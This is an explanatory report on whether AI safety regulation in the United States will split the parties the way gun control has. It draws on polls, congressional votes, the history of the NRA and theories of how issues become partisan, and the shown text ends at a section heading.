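# Whether AI Safety Will Divide American Parties the Way Gun Control Has

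## The question, the argument behind it and who holds which view

AI safety regulation means laws that require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, to guard against severe harm. Such a law might require outside audits before a model is released, or a report to the government when a model acts outside human control. At the end of 2026 the United States had some state laws of this kind but no comprehensive federal one. Six technology executives signed an accord with President Donald Trump in September 2026, but AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) explains that its measures are largely voluntary. Trump has bristled at anything that could hinder the industry. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take control in January 2027, and many of them want binding rules.

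The two American parties have held opposite positions on gun control for decades, and mass shootings have seldom changed federal law. Some people expect AI safety to divide the parties in the same way. This matters because much thinking about AI policy assumes that governments will act once an accident is bad enough. *Warning shots*, an essay in the newsletter The Real AI, says that many people take this for granted, that they have in mind events like Chernobyl and the attacks of September 11, and that some even hope for one. Another campaigner's essay, *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry*, likens the hope to the saying that "regulation is written in blood". If party loyalty can keep a disaster from changing policy, that hope is misplaced.

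In practice, a federal AI safety law needs votes from both parties, because a united party can often block a bill. Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate, and a president's veto stands unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override it. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* therefore treats gridlock on AI as a real possibility until the 2028 elections, even with Democrats in the majority.

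### The argument in four links

The case for a gun-style deadlock is a chain of four claims:

1. Voters divide by party over AI safety.
2. Elected officials divide by party too, so that votes on AI bills follow party lines.
3. The position becomes part of people's identity, and an organized minority votes on it.
4. When a disaster comes, people read it through their party, and the law does not move.

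Political scientists call the process in the first two claims partisan sorting: people who hold one view gather in one party, and people who hold the other view gather in the other. Abortion is a familiar example. In the early 1970s each party had many voters on both sides; today most opponents of legal abortion vote Republican and most supporters vote Democratic. The party gap measures how far the process has gone. It is the percentage of Democrats who give an answer minus the percentage of Republicans who give it. The political scientist Kyle Saunders, in *AIPolitics 19*, cites figures from spring 2026 in which 56 percent of Democrats and 33 percent of Republicans viewed AI unfavorably, which makes a party gap of 23 points. (That is a gap in feeling about AI in general. Gaps on particular rules can be much smaller.)

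An identity issue is one on which a person's position signals membership of a group, so changing one's mind feels like disloyalty. A gun owner who comes to support a licensing law, for example, may not want other gun owners to know. Salience is how much an issue weighs with voters when they choose a candidate, whatever their position on it. MeriTalk's *Democrats Eye Stronger AI Oversight in 120th Congress* reports a November 2026 NBC News exit poll in which 65 percent of Democrats and 39 percent of Republicans called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. A minority can win when an issue is more salient to its members than to the majority. Most people may say they favor a rule but vote on the price of food, while a smaller group votes, donates and organizes on that rule alone.

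The last claim concerns focusing events, which are sudden, visible harms that draw public and official attention to a problem, as the Chernobyl explosion did for nuclear power. The claim also depends on whether federal or state law fails to change. Federal law can override state law, which is called preemption. In 2025, House Republicans proposed preempting most state and local AI rules for ten years, but the Senate rejected the proposal. A federal floor would let stricter state laws stand, while a ceiling would block them. If Congress passed a ceiling after a disaster, the country could end up with weaker AI rules than before.

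### Where the chain can break

Voters can divide while officials still cooperate. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI*, a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians, found that beliefs about who wins and who loses from AI already split voters along existing party lines. The paper concludes that politicians could easily exploit this split, which doesn't mean they have. Meanwhile, Congress passed the Take It Down Act, which covers nonconsensual intimate images, including AI-generated ones. The House vote was 409 to 2.

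Officials can also divide before their voters do, and there is more evidence of this. For NOTUS's *I Tried to Document How Every Member of Congress Feels About AI*, the editor Anusha Mathur sorted 256 members by their public statements and bills. She rated nearly 70 percent of the Republicans as generally positive toward AI and nearly 60 percent of the Democrats as generally critical, though she calls her method subjective and notes that voters of both parties mostly oppose data centers near their homes. Saunders likewise sees a real split among donors, staffers and the policy class, but thinks the public has yet to form hardened camps.

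Legislators can vote along party lines even when no one's identity is at stake. Saunders says most Republican quarrels over AI concern interests, such as who pays for a data center's electricity, and people can bargain over interests. He finds something closer to identity among college-educated Democrats, because AI threatens the value of the degree that brought them into their social world. The economist Arnold Kling, in *Comments on Kyle Saunders*, starts from the view that most people's political identity results from their social identity. He expects the 2028 Democratic convention to boo anyone who praises AI. Saunders himself points out a problem with the theory, which is that older, whiter Democrats drive the hostility, while the younger graduates whose degrees are most exposed are slightly warmer toward AI. If he and Kling are right about who feels most strongly, the intense minority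 on AI would demand regulation, whereas the one on guns opposes it.

A disaster can change the law even if everyone interprets it along party lines. Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the think tank KIRA, says in the interview *The political economy of AI* that Democrats could easily blame an AI-driven harm on the Trump administration's light-touch approach and its ties to the industry. That would matter if Republicans lost an election over it, even if none of them changed their minds.

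Congress may also fail to act after an AI disaster for reasons unrelated to party. *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, an essay that favors a halt to frontier development, cites COVID-19, which caused between 15 and 35 million extra deaths worldwide, yet societies did surprisingly little afterward to prepare for the next pandemic. The essay lists conditions an AI disaster would have to meet to change policy. People must blame AI for it, which is hard when nobody can trace a pathogen's origin. They must also turn against AI development, but the most likely response to an AI-aided cyberattack is to buy more AI for defense. And someone must have a policy ready. Congressional silence after an accident is therefore weak evidence that AI safety is dividing the parties as gun control has. It would be stronger evidence if Democrats and Republicans drew opposite lessons from the same event.

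### Safety and the other AI issues

In this report, AI safety means protection against severe accidents, loss of human control over a system, and deliberate misuse, such as making a pathogen. People use the phrase more loosely in politics. Axios' *AI safety becomes a partisan battlefield* (2024) compared it to "election integrity", which everyone claims to support but defines differently. Many polls and bills on "AI" cover other issues, which may divide the parties differently.

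Child protection is among the least divisive AI issues. National Law Review gives children's online safety, along with export controls on chips, the best odds of passing in the new Congress. Data centers cause more conflict between residents and companies than between the parties. Voters in Festus, Missouri, threw out half their city council over one, and Saunders finds more of this opposition in Republican and rural places than in Democratic cities. Jobs may prove more partisan, since the survey of Americans and Canadians linked the belief that AI replaces workers to support for policies that delay job loss, and found that such beliefs divide voters by party. The sharpest cultural dispute is over "woke AI", the conservative complaint that developers train chatbots to give left-wing answers. The left has its own worry about biased models, and work on that problem is known as AI ethics. The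 post *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* lists association with AI ethics as one of the most plausible ways for safety to become partisan soon.

Fear of falling behind China can divide voters who agree that AI poses a severe risk. Goddard (2026), in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*, summarizes a Politico poll in which 63 percent of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. The same respondents split over whether to slow AI development if that meant falling behind other countries, and Trump's voters in particular wanted to keep the lead.

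These distinctions affect what counts as evidence. In *A Preemption Deal Worth Making*, Leicht argues that most regulation prompted by public anger about jobs or children does nothing to reduce frontier risk, because narrower policies that are easier to evade will satisfy that anger. If he is right, Congress could pass several popular AI laws and leave the safety question unresolved. The exit poll covered AI and data centers together, so nobody can tell how many of those voters were thinking about catastrophe rather than electricity bills.

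### Who expects what

People who think the parties are already sorting on AI look mostly at officials. In September, Basu (2026) wrote in *Washington's AI paralysis* that federal consensus was "almost unimaginable this year". State legislatures introduced nearly 150 AI bills between 2019 and 2022, some with solid support from both parties, but *How new issues become polarized* describes a more contested, partisan field since then. Saunders predicts that AI will sort "the same way trade and immigration did", though he expects this to happen later among ordinary voters.

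Those who expect a cross-party coalition look mostly at voters and at rebels within the parties. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* found that worry about AI was widespread and not concentrated in either party. Seventeen Republican governors opposed the ten-year block on state laws, as Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* recounts, and Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was among the first lawmakers to attack it. Gage (2026), in *The AI Factions*, divides AI politics into six groups, with populists both on the left and in Trump's own movement. *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership*, which discusses the prospects for Trump's second term, even argues that he and his party are far better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. Trump's resistance to binding rules since then counts against that forecast, but Hawley and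 the governors lend some support to a weaker version of it.

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, since one is describing Congress and the other the electorate.

A third group thinks an open political fight would help regulation. An essay on the progressive site Common Dreams calls Trump's alliance with Silicon Valley a moment for Democrats to lead. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge*, also want AI to be an election issue, but they address candidates "of either political party". They criticize the December 2025 executive order in which Trump told his administration to sue states that regulate AI and withhold funds from them. They argue that the order puts technology companies' interests ahead of his movement's populist claims, and that local opposition to data centers could divide his coalition. Their plan is meant to make AI a more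 prominent issue without tying it to one party, but it is uncertain whether a campaign against the president can do both.

### Should advocates stay bipartisan?

AI safety advocates argue over whether the issue will divide the parties as gun control has on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, two sites where many people concerned with AI risk discuss strategy. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* directly compares the two issues. It dates the change in gun politics to 1977, when a convention of the National Rifle Association shifted the group's focus from hunting and marksmanship to defending the right to bear arms, and it warns of a future in which one party opposes all AI safety measures. It recommends keeping any group from becoming the symbolic owner of the cause, and having rival companies report incidents to a shared confidential database so that politicians start from the same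 facts.

The best argument for staying bipartisan comes from climate policy. According to *AI safety can't afford a second cause*, climate activists' message was about as universal as possible, but that did not protect them. Carbon taxes and drilling limits threatened particular industries, which paid to make the subject look left-wing, and activists helped them by taking up every other progressive cause. The essay calls bipartisanship "an unstable equilibrium" that opponents will try to upset. It says safety advocates must still fight over licensing, treaties and control of computing power, but should keep quiet about housing and the Middle East. One commenter thought this history was too simple and pointed to Reform UK, a right-wing British party whose prospective voters split almost evenly over climate action.

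Another commenter rejected the strategy itself. He wrote that the right offers nothing comparable to the left's hostility to AI, and that the right's talk of beating China feeds the AI race. He also argued that advocates' aversion to the left had sent safety-minded people into the AI companies, where they became enablers. The essay's defenders answered that much of the left thinks AI is a scam that does not work, which makes the left an odd ally for people who worry that AI works too well. They added that Republicans would hold the presidency until at least the 2028 election.

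The better argument for a fight is that the quiet route may not work. Hashim, in *AI populism's safety problem*, calls it optimistic, if not naive, to count on strong technocratic rules, and suspects that a populist wave may be the only way to draw attention to catastrophic risk. He is wary of his own conclusion, because safety advocates clashed with progressives who give such risks little weight in primaries in North Carolina and California. Leicht, in *The Flood*, sees a further drawback. The broad alliance against preemption includes unions and child safety groups that would never accept preemption in exchange for a narrow safety law. He thinks the alliance may have deterred sponsors from backing a bipartisan bill by Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, though he doubts that it would have passed anyway. Democrats in Congress have the same disagreement. Roll Call's *Rush to regulate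 AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026) describes two approaches, compromising with Republicans and pursuing sweeping rules.

The choice between a bipartisan and a partisan strategy depends partly on when one expects dangerous AI systems. Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, so before then a partisan campaign can produce hearings, state laws and a party platform, but is unlikely to produce a federal statute. Anyone who expects dangerous systems within two years therefore needs Republican votes, which favors the bipartisan side. A partisan fight looks better to those who expect them later, because a cause that offends nobody is also easy to ignore. The choice also depends on how much regulation one thinks is necessary. *Preventing AI Safety Politicization* concedes that even on guns, both parties' supporters back some limits, such as keeping firearms from people under domestic violence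 restraining orders. A party hostile to AI safety would probably accept some measures too, so a partisan split would be harmful but bearable for someone who thinks modest rules would be enough.

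## How gun control became a party issue

In 1993 Republicans were almost evenly split on guns. When the Pew Research Center, a nonpartisan polling organization, asked Americans whether it was more important to control gun ownership or to protect the right to own guns, Republicans chose control by 47 percent to 45. By 2015 they chose gun rights by 71 percent to 26, while Democrats had moved only slightly, according to *Gun Politics Have Changed, Mostly Among Republicans* (Montanaro, 2015). Nadeem (2024) writes in *Gun attitudes and the 2024 election* that perhaps no topic now divides voters more deeply. The change took about a generation, and the polls and votes from those years provide a standard for judging how far AI has become a party issue in the same way.

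### The party gap in the polls

The polling firm Gallup has asked since 1990 whether laws on firearm sales should be stricter, less strict or unchanged. In 2001, the first year in its comparison by party, Democrats were 17 points more likely than Republicans to want stricter laws. Gallup reported in 2019 that the gap had exceeded 50 points since 2017. *Direction From the American Public on Gun Policy* gives the figures for 2017, Gallup (2018) those for 2018 and *Majorities Still Back Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Weapons Ban* those for 2024. The latest figures come from a local news site's summary, *Gallup* (2026).

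| October of | Democrats wanting stricter laws | Republicans wanting stricter laws | Party gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 90% | 33% | 57 points |
| 2018 | 87% | 31% | 56 points |
| 2024 | 89% | 25% | 64 points |
| 2026 | 89% | 16% | 73 points |

Before 2017, shifts in both parties widened the gap between them on gun laws. Since then, only Republicans' shift has widened it, because about 90 percent of Democrats already wanted stricter laws. In October 2026, for the first time, more Republicans wanted looser laws (31 percent) than stricter ones.

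The national average shows little of how far the two parties have moved apart on gun laws. Sixty percent of all adults wanted stricter laws in 2017, and *Majorities Favor Stricter Gun Laws, Assault Rifle Ban* (Brenan, 2026) puts the figure at 56 percent nine years later.

Pew found a similar trend when it asked whether gun control or gun rights mattered more. Republicans were 18 points more likely than Democrats to put gun rights first in 2000 and 54 points more likely in 2017, according to KPBS's *Americans Agree On Some Gun Restrictions, Pew Survey Finds* (2017). Few issues divide the parties this much. Washington University in St. Louis compared several issues and found a party gap of 62 points on stricter gun laws, 63 on abortion and 36 on immigration levels.

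These polls cannot show how many people changed their minds. A Republican who favored gun control in 2001 may have come to oppose it, or may have kept that opinion and left the party. Either change would widen the gap between the parties.

The size of the gap also depends heavily on the question. The General Social Survey, an academic survey begun in 1972, asks whether a gun buyer should first need a police permit. HuffPost notes that the parties hardly differed on this from the 1970s through the 1990s. The political scientist Steven Miller, in Good Authority, finds that differences emerged after Republicans won the 1994 congressional elections and grew while Barack Obama was president. Even then, most Republicans supported permits. For gun-owning men who called themselves strong Republicans, his model estimated about a 50% chance of support.

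Miller concludes in *What Americans Think About Gun Control* that the deadlock reflects divisions among politicians more than among voters. That was a fair reading of data that ended in 2016, but the partisan gap in Gallup's polling has since grown by another 16 points, so the conclusion fits today's voters less well.

Specific gun proposals usually divide the parties less than the general question of gun laws does. In Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of specific gun policy proposals* (2023), 89 percent of Democrats and 88 percent of Republicans favored keeping guns from people with mental illnesses. A minimum age of 21 for buying a gun was favored by 90 percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans, and a ban on assault-style weapons by 85 and 42 percent. The choice of gun question can therefore make AI look less partisan than guns or just as partisan. A fair comparison pairs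 a general question about AI rules with the general question about gun laws, and a specific AI rule with a specific gun rule.

### How members of Congress voted

In May 1994 the House passed a ban on many semiautomatic rifles, known as assault weapons, by 216 votes to 214. ProPublica's *House Vote 156* lists 38 Republicans in favor and 77 Democrats against. So 115 members, more than a quarter of those voting, voted against most of their own party.

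House members from cities and suburbs tended to vote for the ban, while most from rural, Western and Southern districts voted against it, according to an analysis in the Los Angeles Times (1994). Robert Michel, the Republican leader in the House, voted for it, and Jack Brooks, the Texas Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, voted against it. Another Texas Democrat, Charles Wilson, told the Los Angeles Times (1994) that if he voted for the ban, "I wouldn’t be physically safe when I go home this weekend."

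The ban became law as part of a larger crime bill that Democrats nearly defeated. That August, Brooks and about 50 other Democrats allied with the National Rifle Association (NRA) joined Republicans to block the bill on a procedural vote. Democratic leaders then told President Bill Clinton to drop the ban, but he refused, according to History News Network's *How Congress Passed an Assault Weapons Ban in 1994*. His administration turned to moderate Republicans, who supported the bill in return for stiffer penalties for some crimes and about $3.3 billion in spending cuts, the Los Angeles Times (1994) reported. Today, members of either party seem unlikely to cross party lines on guns in this way.

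The Bipartisan Safer Communities Act became law in June 2022, a month after a gunman killed 21 people at a school in Uvalde, Texas. It added checks on buyers under 21, extended a gun ban to more people convicted of abusing a dating partner, and gave states money for crisis programs. In July the House passed a new assault weapons ban, but it never became law. Missoula Current's *House votes to ban assault weapons in wake of mass shootings* gives the breakdown of the vote.

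| Vote | Result | Republicans in favor | Democrats against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assault weapons ban, House, 1994 | 216–214 | 38 | 77 |
| Assault weapons ban, House, 2022 | 217–213 | 2 | 5 |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, House, 2022 | 234–193 | 14 | 0 |
| Bipartisan Safer Communities Act, Senate, 2022 | 65–33 | 15 | 0 |

The two House votes on assault weapons are the closest thing to a controlled comparison. The policies were similar and the vote totals were almost identical, but the number of members who voted against most of their party fell from 115 to seven.

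The 29 Republican votes for the Safer Communities Act show that some agreement is still possible on an issue that divides the parties. But it was a much milder law, so the votes don't show that the divide had closed. Republican support was higher in the Senate, where 15 of 50 voted yes, than in the House, where fewer than 7 percent of those voting did. Elections may be part of the reason, since only two of the 15 senators were running again that year and four were about to retire.

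In 1994, 78 percent of the House Republicans who voted opposed the assault weapons ban, yet Republican voters had split almost evenly on Pew's broader question about guns the year before. The vote and the poll covered different questions, but politicians seem to have divided first, and voters followed over the next two decades. If so, voters who agree across party lines today on guns or AI may stop agreeing once their leaders have split.

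### How gun ownership became an identity

Many gun owners see owning a gun as part of who they are, whereas most people who oppose a tax don't see their opposition that way. In a 2017 Pew survey summarized by YubaNet, 73 percent of gun owners said they could never see themselves without a gun, and 49 percent said that all or most of their friends owned guns. Mark Joslyn, a University of Kansas political scientist and author of *The Gun Gap* (2020), told the Lawrence Journal-World ("KU study explores widening political divide related to gun ownership") that many owners share family traditions and a belief in self-reliance and freedom from government intrusion. Those values fit easily with a conservative party.

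The NRA turned this way of life into a political force, the political scientist Matthew Lacombe argues in *Firepower* (2021). He compared decades of editorials in the NRA's magazine, *American Rifleman*, with ordinary people's letters to newspapers about gun control. The editorials portrayed gun owners as law-abiding, patriotic citizens, and their opponents as politicians, bureaucrats and journalists who looked down on them. Letter writers who opposed gun control described themselves in much the same terms. When a bill came up, the magazine presented it as an attack on people like its readers and urged them to write to Congress. The NRA's training programs and shooting clubs gave people a reason to belong even when no bill was pending.

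In Lacombe's account, the gun-owner identity came well before its tie to a party. The NRA was building it by the 1930s, when both parties had plenty of gun owners. The association became more openly political after its 1977 convention, and in 1980 it endorsed a presidential candidate for the first time, Ronald Reagan. The Republican Party thus gained a constituency that already knew how to lobby. But the alliance took time to become exclusive, and there were still about 50 NRA Democrats in 1994.

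The NRA still calls itself nonpartisan, as it did in a 2025 article from its lobbying arm, NRA-ILA, titled *President Trump's GOP Leads Polling on Crime and Guns, To No Surprise*. In October 2026, the NRA was advertising in the Texas Senate race as part of a multimillion-dollar campaign to keep what NRA-ILA called "pro-gun majorities" in Congress, both Republican at the time.

The NRA's influence does not explain the whole divide, though. Joslyn and his colleagues studied how gun owners and non-owners voted in presidential elections from 1972 to 2012. Much of the growing difference came from non-owners, who favored Democrats far more strongly than before, according to the University of Kansas' *Gun ownership emerges as a divide, can shape political behavior, study finds* (2017). The NRA was not recruiting these people, but it may have repelled them, or they may have moved toward the Democrats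 for other reasons, such as living in cities. Miller notes that the party gap on police permits grew in the Obama years while the NRA was warning that Obama would take people's guns, but the timing does not show that the warnings caused it.

Even owning a gun has become more partisan. Republicans were 16 points more likely than Democrats to own one in 2007–2012, FOX 13 Seattle's *Here's how US gun ownership has evolved over the past decade* reports from Gallup data. The gap was 28 points in 2019–2024, according to Bearing Arms' *Gallup Survey of Gun Owners Offers (Mostly) Good News for 2A Supporters* (2024). Party still predicts opinion on gun laws better than ownership does. Gallup found in 2017 that the gap between owners and non-owners on stricter laws had ranged from 25 to 38 points over the years, while the parties were then 57 points apart. Many Republicans who don't own guns also oppose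 new gun laws, so by this stage the opposition reflects party identity as much as gun-owner identity.

### Why popular background checks did not become law

Federal law has required licensed dealers to run background checks on buyers since the Brady Act of 1993, but many private sellers don't have to. Pew Research Center's *Gun Policy Remains Divisive, But Several Proposals Still Draw Bipartisan Support* (2018) found that 91 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans wanted checks on private sales and at gun shows. In April 2013, four months after a gunman killed 26 people at Sandy Hook Elementary School in Connecticut, a bill to extend checks to gun shows and online sales won 54 votes in the Senate. It failed because it needed 60 to overcome a filibuster, which lets a minority of senators block a vote on a bill.

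The measure's 54 votes were too few to overcome the filibuster, and 46 senators voted against it even though most of their constituents wanted it. One reason is that opponents of gun control care more about the issue and do more about it, as Miller notes. In Pew Research Center's 2017 survey, gun owners were more likely than other people to contact officials about gun policy (*Views of stricter gun laws vary*, 2017). A senator who hears mainly from opponents may reasonably expect them to remember the vote.

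Polls offer less support for a second version of this argument, that only gun-rights supporters base their vote on the issue. In a 2017 Gallup poll, a quarter of registered voters said they would only vote for a candidate who shared their view on guns, and Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to say so. Opponents of gun control seem to have an advantage because they are better organized and more persistent between elections.

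Support for background checks is also weaker than it looks in polls. When Maine held a referendum on checks for private sales in 2016, 52 percent voted no. An opposition campaign can raise doubts about details that a one-sentence poll question leaves out. Many Republicans also doubt that gun laws work. In Gallup's 2017 survey, 71 percent of Republicans and Republican leaners said new laws would not reduce mass shootings at all, compared with 17 percent of Democrats and Democratic leaners. Someone can approve of background checks in principle and still see no reason to punish a senator who votes against them.

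The constitutional right to bear arms also played a part, mostly as a political argument. In *District of Columbia v. Heller* (2008), the Supreme Court held that the Second Amendment protects an individual's right to own a gun, but it also described conditions on commercial gun sales as presumptively lawful, so a background check was probably legal. Opponents could still present even a modest check as a step toward taking away a constitutional right.

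Stronger gun control measures face a legal barrier. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that gun laws must fit the country's historical tradition of regulation. In the first week of December 2026 it heard a case on whether states and local governments may ban semiautomatic rifles, and many observers expect it to rule against the bans, according to Burton and Radcliffe (2026) in *Why the assault weapons debate isn’t going anywhere*.

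### Whether disasters changed the law

An organized group can keep a shocking event from changing the law, whether or not the parties have taken opposite sides on the issue. In October 1991, when the parties were much less divided on guns than they are now, a gunman killed 23 people at a cafeteria in Killeen, Texas. The next day the House voted 247 to 177 to remove a ban on 13 kinds of semiautomatic weapon from a crime bill, as the Los Angeles Times' *THE HOUSE : Gun Control* recorded. The NRA's chief lobbyist, Wayne LaPierre, attributed the result to fear that the ban would spread to popular hunting firearms, the Los Angeles Times' *Ban on Assault Rifles, Big Ammo Clips Dies in House* reported. People who compare AI with guns often assume that mass shootings failed to change the law because the parties had already divided, but this case counts against that.

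Party sorting also did not stop Congress from passing a gun law in 2022, when the party gap was far wider than in 1991. Speed probably helped, because the law was enacted a month after the Uvalde shooting, while the Senate had taken four months just to vote after Sandy Hook. Public support for stricter laws faded after both shootings. According to Gallup, it rose to 66 percent in the month after Uvalde and was back to 57 percent by October. After Sandy Hook it had fallen from 58 percent to just under half, and only 23 percent of Republicans wanted stricter laws in 2013.

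The 2022 law was also narrow. It dealt mostly with young buyers, domestic abuse and mental health, where Republican voters already accepted some limits. Pew Research Center's *Key facts about Americans and guns* reports that the parties still differed sharply after it passed, both over the law and over whether it would work.

Once the parties have divided over an issue, the response to a disaster depends on which party holds office. The assault weapons ban is the clearest example. A Democratic House passed it in 1994. Republicans won the House that November, and in March 1996 they brought up a bill to repeal it (Voteview, *104th Congress > House > Vote 958*). One speaker urged Republicans, as the self-described party of law and order, to keep the ban (Congressional Record, 1996). The House voted 239 to 173 for repeal, but the Senate did not act, so the ban survived until 2004, when a Republican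 Congress let it expire. A Democratic House passed a new ban in 2022, but it stalled in the evenly divided Senate, as VOA had reported it probably would.

The presidency also matters. Gallup noted in autumn 2019 that Trump had seemed open to new gun laws after several deadly shootings that summer, but that his administration had then backed away. In 2022, under Joe Biden, Congress passed a new gun law. These are only two cases, and Trump did use a regulation to ban bump stocks, devices that make a rifle fire faster, after the Las Vegas shooting of 2017. The Supreme Court struck the ban down in 2024. States have moved in opposite directions depending on which party governs them. TheGunMag reports that 11 have banned assault weapons, while 29 let people carry a gun without a permit.

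Because of the filibuster, a gun control bill usually needs sixty votes in the Senate. Such a bill can still pass when supporters and opponents have sorted into separate parties, but the sixtieth vote is harder to find because fewer members of the other party will cross over, and supporters get less in a compromise.

Party can also affect whether people feel threatened, which limits how much a disaster can unite them. In 2015, 48 percent of Republicans and 32 percent of Democrats worried that they or a relative would become a victim of a mass shooting. By 2026 the pattern had reversed, to 21 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats.

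### Five measures to apply to AI

The history of gun control suggests five things to check when someone says that AI safety is becoming a party issue in the same way. AI safety could resemble gun control on some of them and not on others.

1. The party gap on a general question about stricter rules. On guns it went from 17 points in 2001 to 73 in 2026. A gap on one specific AI rule belongs beside a figure such as the 12 points on private background checks.
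2. Roll-call unity, meaning how few members vote against most of their own party when the two parties' majorities disagree. About 27 percent did so on assault weapons in 1994 and under 2 percent in 2022. Near-unanimous votes reveal little here, because there was no party line to cross.
3. Identity. Gun owners had a possession, a pastime and friends in common long before they had a party. For AI, the test is whether people see a position on safety as part of who they are, and whether they resent a rule as an insult to people like them.
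4. Organized intensity, and which side has it. The NRA gave the opponents of gun control members who would write and call year after year. Money alone, such as the AI industry's super PACs spend, can frighten politicians but does not supply such members.
5. Legal barriers. The filibuster applies to AI bills as it does to gun bills, but no amendment protects a right to build AI, although developers can appeal to free speech. These barriers can stop a law that most voters in both parties want, so a failed bill is not by itself evidence of sorting.

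## How new issues come to divide the parties

Gun control took about a generation to divide Democratic and Republican voters, and members of Congress seem to have divided first. Political scientists disagree about how typical that order is. Many think leaders split and voters copy them. Others think leaders often find a split that already exists among voters and exploit it. If the first group is right, voters' current agreement on AI safety may last only until leaders take sides. If the second is right, polls taken before then can show which side each party will take.

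### Leaders divide first

Carmines and Stimson (1986), in *On the Structure and Sequence of Issue Evolution*, start from the observation that most issues lie dormant most of the time and interest only specialists and the people directly affected. Occasionally an issue breaks out and changes what the parties stand for, which they call issue evolution. It has four steps:

1. Politicians in the two parties take visibly different positions.
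2. Voters notice the difference.
3. Voters care about it enough to like one party more and the other less.
4. People with opposite views gather in opposite parties.

The last step often begins with a noticeable burst of sorting that is too small to remake the party system. Many of these bursts fade. When one lasts, the rest of the change is slow because it depends on older voters dying and younger ones choosing a party based on its new position.

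Carmines and Stimson tested the sequence on racial desegregation, using votes in Congress from 1945 to 1980. At the start, Republicans were the more liberal party on race because Southerners had great influence among the Democrats. Northern Democrats began to change this after the 1958 elections, and by 1980 the parties had traded places. When a national survey asked in 1960 which party was more likely to see that Black Americans got fair treatment in jobs and housing, about 23 percent of voters named the Democrats, 21 percent named the Republicans and 56 percent saw no difference. Most voters did not see a difference until around 1964, the year the Republicans nominated Barry Goldwater, who had voted against the Civil Rights Act. People with the strongest views on desegregation, for or against, had liked the two parties about equally in 1956 and 1960, but after 1964 their views were correlated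 with which party they preferred.

This is good evidence that the sequence can happen but poor evidence of how often it does, because Carmines and Stimson chose race as the issue they thought most likely to have followed their pattern. They also offer no way to tell in advance which dormant issue will come to divide the parties.

For AI safety, the theory predicts that Congress will divide first, that voters will then learn which party wants stricter rules, and that the party gap will widen over many years. The early signs fit, since Mathur's ratings for NOTUS already show members of Congress leaning in opposite directions, while Saunders sees no hardened camps among the public. But the signs would look the same if the issue were about to go dormant. It would count against the theory if voters divided firmly by party before their leaders did. The theory would also be wrong about AI if leaders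 stayed divided through several elections and most voters still could not say which party wanted stricter rules. A small party gap in 2026 does not count against it, because voters needed about five years to notice the change on race.

### How voters pick up their party's position

A party cue is a signal of where a party or its leader stands, which voters use to form their own opinions. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) describes these cues as shortcuts that save people the effort of working out an answer. People rely on them most when the science is too hard for them to understand, although the cues are often unreliable.

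The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). People must first receive a message, and they then accept or resist it depending on whether it fits their existing politics. When a pollster calls, they answer from whatever comes to mind. The theory implies that when leaders of both parties agree, the people who follow politics most closely should agree with them most. When leaders disagree, those people should be furthest apart, because they have heard the most cues and know which ones to reject.

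Climate change fits this prediction, but evolution does not. In *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, Tesler (2017) found that how much news conservatives took in was perhaps the best predictor of whether they doubted global warming, but had no influence on whether they doubted evolution. He also found, by comparing periods and countries and running an experiment, that opinion about global warming changed with the amount of ideological messaging. Scientists agree on both subjects, so scientific consensus alone does not determine whether politicians can lead opinion.

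The gun polls don't show whether people changed their party or their opinion. Gabriel Lenz studied this question in *Follow the Leader?* (2012), using surveys of the same people before and after an issue became prominent. He found that voters mostly adopted the policy views of the politicians they already supported, and seldom changed their vote to match their views.

If Zaller's account holds for AI, the party gap will be widest among people who follow politics and small among those who don't. A gap of the same size in both groups would suggest that something other than party cues is causing it, such as people's jobs or where they live. If Lenz's finding holds, a campaign full of arguments about AI will change people's opinions about AI more often than their votes, so many Republicans deserting their party over AI would be evidence against it. Party cues may also be weaker in daily life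 than these theories suggest, since Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party cues in real news stories barely change most people's policy views.

### When voters are there first

The political scientist Neil O'Brian offers the main challenge to this picture in his book *Roots of Polarization*, which he discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How racial realignment ignited the culture war*. In surveys going back to the 1930s and 1940s, he found that people who were conservative on race also tended to be conservative on gun control and abortion, decades before the parties took clear positions on either. When the parties split over civil rights in the 1960s, white Southern conservatives began moving to the Republicans and brought their other opinions with them.

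Politicians then courted those voters. In the 1976 Republican primaries, Ronald Reagan challenged President Gerald Ford by appealing to the party's new conservatives, partly on abortion, and Ford moved to the right to hold him off. O'Brian accepts that leaders drive opinion once the parties' positions are settled, but he thinks they mostly follow voters while an issue is new.

Republican leaders may have been responding to a growing part of their own electorate in the 1994 House vote on assault weapons, even though the vote looks like a case of leaders taking sides before voters did. Over the previous 30 years, the party had gained voters who were more likely to oppose gun control.

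Activists did not always end up in the party they preferred. Many early opponents of abortion were otherwise liberal Democrats who wanted to work through the Democratic Party but found more allies among Republicans. Leading figures of the religious right would also have preferred the Democrats, whom they considered better organized. AI safety groups that want to stay bipartisan could likewise end up tied to one party if its voters are much more receptive.

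O'Brian's theory predicts that the parties will split over AI along whichever older divide already separates its supporters from its opponents. He adds that in the 1970s and 1980s people's economic views had no relation to their views on abortion, so parties that differed only on economics could have taken either side of it. The same may be true of AI. If opinions on AI safety are unrelated to opinions on race, religion and the size of government, O'Brian's theory gives no reason to expect a split. If the parties split anyway, that would be evidence for the theories in which leaders take sides before voters do.

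### Which party owns AI

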